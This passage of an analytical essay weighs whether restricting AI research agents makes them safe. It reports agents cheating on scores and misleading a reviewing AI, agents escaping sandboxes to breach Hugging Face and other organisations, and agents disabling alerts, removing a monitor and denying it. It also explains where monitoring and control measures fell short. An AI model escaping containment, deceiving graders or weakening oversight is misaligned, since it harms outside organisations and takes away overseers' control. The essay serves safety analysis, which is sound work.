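Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test their ideas and improve them. This was a serious handicap because an idea scored zero if it failed to improve even one test. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's general abilities. A second attempt might have fixed some of the failed ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, which favours lucky scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 2 points,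 the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was.

The human and automated ideas could be very similar. For reducing deception, the best human idea and the best automated idea both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gave without pressure. The agents mainly added cheap repetition. One agent cost about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. Paying one person for eight hours cost $1,200. Starting agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without.

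For all ten problems, the retrained models scored lower on a test of following instructions, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check on general abilities was too coarse to reject methods that caused drops of this size. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore have made the models less useful.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often they resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt. However, the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

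### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The plan eventually requires shaping the next advanced model, which is riskier than retraining small ones. In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one raised the model's score on an audit of all ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

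The agent had one of the most dangerous inputs in the table, influence over a stronger model's training, but it could only write training data and couldn't change the training method. Chen and colleagues imposed this limit to keep the work cheap and fast, but it could also make the work easier to supervise. The winning set had only about 2,400 examples, which a person could read in 40 hours at one a minute. At the same rate, the 300,000 pairs of answers used for a published model called Tülu 3 would take 5,000 hours.

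A reviewer who checks every example for harmful content could still miss a pattern spread across hundreds of them, much as the monitor in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment missed the hidden nationality. The laboratory would also have to test what the new model had learned, preferably with tests that the agent hadn't seen or helped to design.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on work that has no simple score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, asked the agent to answer them, and had researchers who wrote the original papers review the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data that no longer resembles its training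 data.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had much more freedom than those in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, full use of a virtual computer and access to the open web. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical problems and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to repair one software bug, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

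The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors', but abandoned them after small and poorly designed tests. In the study of personalities, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, saw some early promise and stopped exploring after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added qualifications instead of looking for a better approach. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

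These papers would probably have failed even with more access, since the agents left so much of what they had unused. The evidence gives little support to the idea that limited access is what holds automated research back. The two experiments are hard to compare, though, because they used different kinds of task. If agents learn to make good use of a week and a large budget, taking those away will hinder their research more.

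The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Developers have since released stronger models, and the results describe what agents could do in mid-2026, so they may not apply to the next generation.

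The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The experiment would need to include some good papers to test whether AI could help people check research.

### Results that people can't check

Problems with a measurable score may be the easy part of alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system tries to deceive them. Their main concern is the developer's estimate, at the end of the research, of the chance that the next model is secretly pursuing its own aims.

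Nobody can measure that chance directly. Researchers can test a model's honesty or look for warning signs inside it, but they have to judge what the results imply about behaviour in situations they can't safely create. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic mistakes in this judgement. An AI system that learns from human approval may learn the same mistakes, and the errors that remain in its work will tend to be the ones its reviewers are worst at noticing. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

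Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. It runs five tests that a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all five, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 in 28,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every dangerous model pass. The chance of danger is then about 1 in 180, and another five tests with the same possible flaw would barely change it. Automated researchers could easily produce hundreds of such tests, which might make the developer much more confident without making the model much safer.

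Other sciences correct their mistakes over time, but a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone notices a mistake in alignment research. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replied that alignment could be harder to automate than capabilities research, however much effort people put in, because it depends on human judgement and may not allow a second try. In capabilities research, the reader argued, developers can eventually use revenue and other objective measures to tell whether AI has improved, and they can recover from a failed attempt.

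### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith accepts much of this, but he thinks the part that people can check is larger and more useful than the objection implies. Much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where researchers test hypotheses by experiment. People have a good record of judging such work, and experiments on AI models run far faster than experiments on cells. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as working out an overall strategy, where people can test an answer only by thinking and arguing about it.

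He proposes using the checkable research to find better ways of checking the rest. For instance, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the system's help, using different methods of questioning it. If a method led them to the right answers, it might also help people judge alignment research they couldn't evaluate alone. Researchers could also train a system on easy problems and test whether it behaved well on harder ones they could still check, before relying on it for problems they couldn't.

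Bowkis and colleagues also consider these the leading approaches, but neither yet solves their problem. Methods that divide a question into parts, or have AI systems debate it, don't show people how to combine evidence that shares hidden flaws. Good behaviour on harder problems is evidence about the next level of difficulty only if the pattern continues, and a scheming system could behave well wherever it expected people to check.

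Restricting a system's access doesn't solve this either, because people act on its research. A system with no internet connection could still recommend a safety test with a hidden weakness, and the laboratory would apply that test to every later model. The system could also do worse research than it was capable of, which would be hard to notice if nobody knew what good work looked like. Carlsmith therefore thinks using scheming systems for alignment research would be very dangerous. If people did so, he would want them to check the results with strong methods, prevent the system from holding back its best work, and block its other routes to power. He thinks this is more realistic for experiments than for conceptual work, and that it should last only until researchers can rule out scheming.

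People could keep the final judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect this in the early stages of automation, with agents running experiments while people set the direction and weigh the evidence. The agents would have little influence over the decision itself, but they would make many small choices about which behaviour to test and how to describe it. A person who read only their summaries could reach a confident conclusion from a biased selection of results.

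### What would show that restricted systems suffice

A convincing test would need a problem whose answer the experimenters knew and the AI system didn't. One group could train hidden faults into some models, leave others alone and keep the list secret. The restricted AI system would then examine the models on an isolated computer, with a fixed library and limited computing power. It could propose training data to fix any faults it found, but people would decide whether to use it. Finally, the system would estimate the chance that each model was still dangerous.

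The experimenters could give the same AI system wider access to another set of models, letting it change their weights and choose how to retrain them. The difference in results would show how much the restrictions hinder its research. In some runs, they could also tell the system to sabotage its research, to see whether human reviewers noticed.

Restricted systems would be good enough for these faults if they found and fixed about as many as the freer ones, if their estimates matched the secret list, and if reviewers caught the sabotage. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the models declared safe were dangerous, the experimenters would need to check about 60 such models in a row and find no hidden fault. To show that fewer than 1% were dangerous, they would need about 300.

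The result would also have to hold when the models being studied were much more capable than the AI system studying them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only two points apart, at 156 and 158, on the capabilities index that Chen and colleagues used. If the restricted system kept up at that gap but missed more faults as the gap widened, developers would have to advance in small steps and repeat the test at each one. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, so a failure in this test would be stronger evidence than a success.

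## Whether restrictions remove the opportunities they are meant to remove

Keeping an AI researcher on an isolated computer makes it less useful whether or not the isolation works. If the isolation fails, the laboratory has given up that usefulness for very little safety. The laboratory may even be worse off than with no isolation, because it may have relaxed its other precautions in the belief that the isolation worked.

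The firm that had four permissions to grant shows how much depends on this. By refusing to let its agent run for a week with credentials, it gave up 10 units of value to avoid a 5% chance of losing 400, or 20 units on average. That calculation assumed that the agent would never get credentials some other way. If the refusal prevents only a share *q* of the expected loss, it is worthwhile when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *v*

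where *p* is the chance of the loss, *L* is its size and *v* is the value the firm gives up. Here *q* has to be more than 10/20, or 50%. A refusal that prevented 40% of the expected loss would save 8 units and cost 10.

### Strategies that people can't foresee or recognise

Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty in blocking an advanced system's routes to power is that it might use strategies beyond human ability. People can't block a strategy they haven't thought of, and watching the system doesn't help if they can't recognise the strategy while it is being carried out. He considers oversight especially useful because recognising a bad action is usually easier than listing every possible one beforehand.

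Oversight can still fail if there are too few checks to catch a handful of bad actions, or if the checks come too late. Carlsmith considers these problems more practical than fundamental, because other AI systems could do the checking, and with enough computing power they could do it quickly and thoroughly.

Carlsmith is more worried about whether people could trust those other systems. People would probably need help from a similarly capable AI to notice a strategy beyond human ability, and an AI checker with bad aims might approve actions it should report. Developers could plant bad actions to see whether the checker flags them, limit how the two systems communicate, or reword what passes between them to destroy hidden messages. He thinks such measures could help, particularly with weaker systems, but calls relying on them to contain a superintelligence "an extremely dicey game".

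He therefore expects restrictions to work best on systems that fall short of superintelligence, because they have fewer strategies available and people could detect more of those strategies. But a system that was unusually good at hacking might find strategies that people couldn't detect. He thinks that by the time developers build a full superintelligence, they will probably also need a mature science of shaping its aims.

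### Why a leaky barrier can still help

Carlsmith adds that restriction is a matter of degree, because a barrier that a system could get past may still change what it finds worth trying. For example, the employee who considered robbing her company's payment system would hold back even with a 60% chance of success.

This works only if the agent has something to lose. An agent in training may lose nothing if an attempt fails, and if it can't complete its task by permitted means, it may also gain nothing by staying within its limits. In the inequality from Carlsmith's analysis, both *F*, the agent's aversion to failure, and *N*, its satisfaction with carrying on as normal, are then zero. In that case, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile unless the agent has strong inhibitions about the method.

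A developer can also raise *N*. Carlsmith suggests rewarding systems for cooperating, using rewards that they find credible and that depend on their good conduct. In training, a developer might give an agent full credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. The agent would then have less reason to test the barrier, even though the barrier is no stronger.

### The breach of Hugging Face

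In the spring of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested agents in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Some tasks allowed limited web browsing. Agents could also fetch software through an internal service instead of contacting outside sites directly. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says these controls balanced security and usefulness given its understanding of the threat at the time. The agents began getting around the controls two months before the breach.

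| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent needed online files it couldn't reach, and tried unsuccessfully to break through the internal service | Had set the impossible task by accident |
| 26 May | Some agents reached the internet, helped by messages that others had left on the service | One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the service during a cybersecurity test | Investigated an alert, but let the test continue |
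| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable | Took it offline, fixed the known flaws and restarted cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents used a different flaw to reach the internet | Didn't yet know |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Didn't yet know |
| 19–20 July | | Noticed suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face and began containing it |

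The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private collections of code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists four other services as victims. OpenAI's report describes agents using exposed login details at several outside services but attacking only one besides Hugging Face.

METR's separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Even with an aim much more modest than taking over the world, the agents gained access that nobody meant them to have, because it looked useful for their task.

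A barrier that stops nearly every attempt can still fail when many agents try to get past it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of getting out, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%. The agents could also share what they learned, so one success would make the next easier.

The breach fits parts of Carlsmith's argument better than others. Nobody foresaw the flaws that the agents used, some of which were previously unknown, and OpenAI was slow to respond, beginning containment in July, 55 days after the agents first reached the internet in May. But people could recognise what was happening, although they misjudged how serious it was. One team saw forbidden internet access in May, and the June alert led staff to the right test within about a day of the agents taking control.

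OpenAI had also run the tests without the cybersecurity safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that it uses in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. It believes its product safeguards would have detected the attack. The sandbox therefore had to contain the agents with far fewer other safeguards in place than a deployed model normally has.

### From July to November

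On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had set up wrongly. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and that code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The intrusions show that OpenAI wasn't alone in failing to separate its tests from the real world, but they are weaker evidence that agents can defeat a well-built barrier.

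OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach by halting much of the work in which its most capable models could run code or use tools. It restarted each kind of work once that work met new security requirements. It also expanded its monitoring, which hadn't covered every training and test run that used tools.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate by METR and Redwood Research that only about 75–94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. If a harmful action had been equally likely to occur anywhere in that activity, it would have gone unmonitored at least 6–25% of the time. An agent that knew which sessions were unmonitored could have avoided monitoring much more often. The figures describe the system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, according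 to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the published summary, so outsiders can't fully judge the findings.

The next failure came in September, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Diario TI reports that a research model had to identify a blog post's author from clues. When its search tool found nothing useful, it exploited a faulty network setting and questioned a public chatbot. NDTV dates this to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), gives 20 September.

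Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that this time staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer. But the model continued for about two and a half hours, although OpenAI allows staff only 30 minutes to investigate before pausing. The delay did little damage because the model was only asking questions. In July, by contrast, agents were inside another company's systems for several days.

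OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, abandoned further training of the one that had escaped, and resumed the rest on 1 October. Early that month, two agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary programming for employees. Clubic reports that one turned off alerts to the security team, while the other removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI concluded that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. A stronger network barrier wouldn't have prevented this, because the agents needed access to the code for their work, and that code included the monitoring.

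By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, NDTV reports. It is hard to tell from this count how serious each incident was or how many happened before the company tightened its controls.

### What training without the internet costs

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a new approach to containment in which the company's most capable ("frontier") models train without access to the live internet. They still use browsers, programming tools and other software, but search a stored copy of the web. The September escape was from this offline environment, so the restriction had already failed once when OpenAI announced it as policy.

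OpenAI's decision to cut off internet access for frontier model training is a good test of how much usefulness a severe restriction gives up. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". OpenAI evidently found a substitute for most of what the models had been getting from the connection, even though live access might seem essential for training agents that browse websites and use apps for their users.

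In August, before the second pause, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the change to tighter security. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and many other projects were still waiting to move to safer environments. The September pause lasted 11 days, bringing the total to 25, though the two pauses stopped different work. A developer that lost 25 days of training every year would lose about 7% of its training time.

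Testing the new barriers also took a lot of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the agents looking for weaknesses used "hundreds of billions of tokens", the small pieces of text that models process. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. But this expense will recur, as the cost of monitoring does, because the company has reserved computing power for continuous testing and made the tests part of deciding whether training can go ahead.

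OpenAI has reported no loss of ability from training offline, but it doesn't appear to have published a comparison with models trained on the live internet. A model can learn to search and read from stored pages, but they are less useful for learning to deal with a website that changes every minute or a shopkeeper who replies to messages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments, which could provide some of this practice. Any remaining weakness might first become obvious when customers use the finished model. That would also be the model's first extended contact with live websites, where it might not behave as well as it did offline.

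Stricter isolation would probably cost much more. OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments, which its researchers control remotely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating the computers from the internet would require research teams to work at the data centres. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he doubted whether the extra security would justify the expense. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer was more hopeful about sandboxes, saying they are harder to build than outsiders assume but the problem is tractable.

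A stored copy of the web is a good substitute for the live web in training because the model needs practice more than results. It can practise booking a flight on a fake website, but a user who wants to travel needs a real booking. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that developers can restrict training without giving up much, but not that users could accept the same restriction.

### Have agents outgrown their limits?

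The events of 2026 can support the view that agents are becoming too capable for the limits people set for them. In July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests, but a day later agents reached the internet again by another route. In September, a model got out of an environment that the company had spent two months strengthening. OpenAI then searched its own defences and found more weaknesses. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about yet.

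Removing one route does little to reduce an agent's tendency to look for others, and reports of attempts have continued. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that a research model had tried to reach the internet after its approved connection failed, and that another had tried to mislead the AI systems that graded its work. Both resemble the agent in May that kept looking for a way to complete an impossible task.

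Someone more hopeful about restrictions could answer that most of these failures came from faulty set-ups. OpenAI gave agents a flawed shared service, ran tests without its usual safeguards, and let a test continue after an alert. In September, it got a network setting wrong and its automatic stop failed. Anthropic misconfigured its tests. Competent staff can correct all of these mistakes, and OpenAI corrected many of them with a few weeks' delay and some extra computing power.

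There is some evidence that the corrections help. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed actions, however, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computers. OpenAI also already knew about the situations it tested, and known situations are probably easier to guard against than new ones.

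Every escape reveals some fault in the set-up, so calling the set-up faulty doesn't settle much. It matters more whether ordinary care could have prevented the escape. The September network setting seems to be a fault that ordinary care could have avoided. The July flaws were previously unknown and therefore harder to guard against, although OpenAI could have limited the damage by acting on earlier warnings.

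The faulty set-ups seem to explain more of the harm from the agents of 2026 than strategies beyond human recognition do. People could understand the agents' actions once they looked, and alerts in June and September gave them a chance to intervene. If the agents had used strategies people couldn't recognise, better alarms and faster responses would have made little difference. But the record includes only incidents that people noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents escape without leaving a recognisable trace.

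Agents found new routes quickly, which is a reason to doubt that the fixes will last. OpenAI seems to share some of this doubt. In November, it wrote that the Hugging Face breach had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It kept frontier training offline and said its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

### Evidence that would settle it

Only a long period without escapes would be encouraging. OpenAI began containing the July breach 62 days before the September escape. If escapes happen at random, once every 62 days on average, the chance of seeing none in the 48 days between the restart on 1 October and OpenAI's post of 18 November would be *e*^(−48/62), or about 46%. So even if no agent escaped in that time, we couldn't yet tell whether the new barriers had made any difference. At the same rate, the chance of seeing no escapes would fall to 5% over about 186 days.

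Developers could learn more quickly why models escape a sandbox by testing several generations of models against the same unchanged one. If a new model found ways out that its predecessor had missed with the same budget, the models' growing ability would be the cause. If both found the same few faults, and neither found any more after engineers had fixed them, carelessness in building the sandbox would be the better explanation.

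The number of flaws found in successive searches would also help estimate how many remain. Suppose three equally expensive searches by the same model find 40, 20 and 10 flaws, with engineers fixing each batch before the next search. If the pattern continues, about 10 remain for that model to find. If the searches find 40 flaws each time, nobody can estimate from them how many are left. Carlsmith cautions that a failed search proves little unless the searchers are about as capable as the system to be contained and try as hard as they can. A search run on a copy of the sandbox may also miss a flaw because the copy lacks the feature that would let an agent out of the real one.

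Testing whether people can recognise an escape requires a different experiment. A developer could secretly instruct some agents to break specific rules inside a sealed copy of its systems, then record how many violations the monitors noticed and how long staff took to stop the agents. An alert that arrives after 12 minutes is of little use if an agent can do serious harm in five, or if the person who receives it needs two hours to act. If the share of unnoticed violations rose with each new model while the monitoring stayed the same, that would support Carlsmith's concern about strategies people can't recognise.

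The usefulness lost to the restriction is easier to measure. OpenAI could train two small models in the same way, except that one practised on a stored copy of the web and the other on live websites under close supervision. It could then compare them on new tasks on live sites. Small models would be less likely to find a way to cause harm, though the result might not hold for larger ones. If the offline model completed 78% of the tasks and the other 80%, a developer would lose very little, but if the figures were 50% and 80%, rivals who kept their models connected would have a large advantage.
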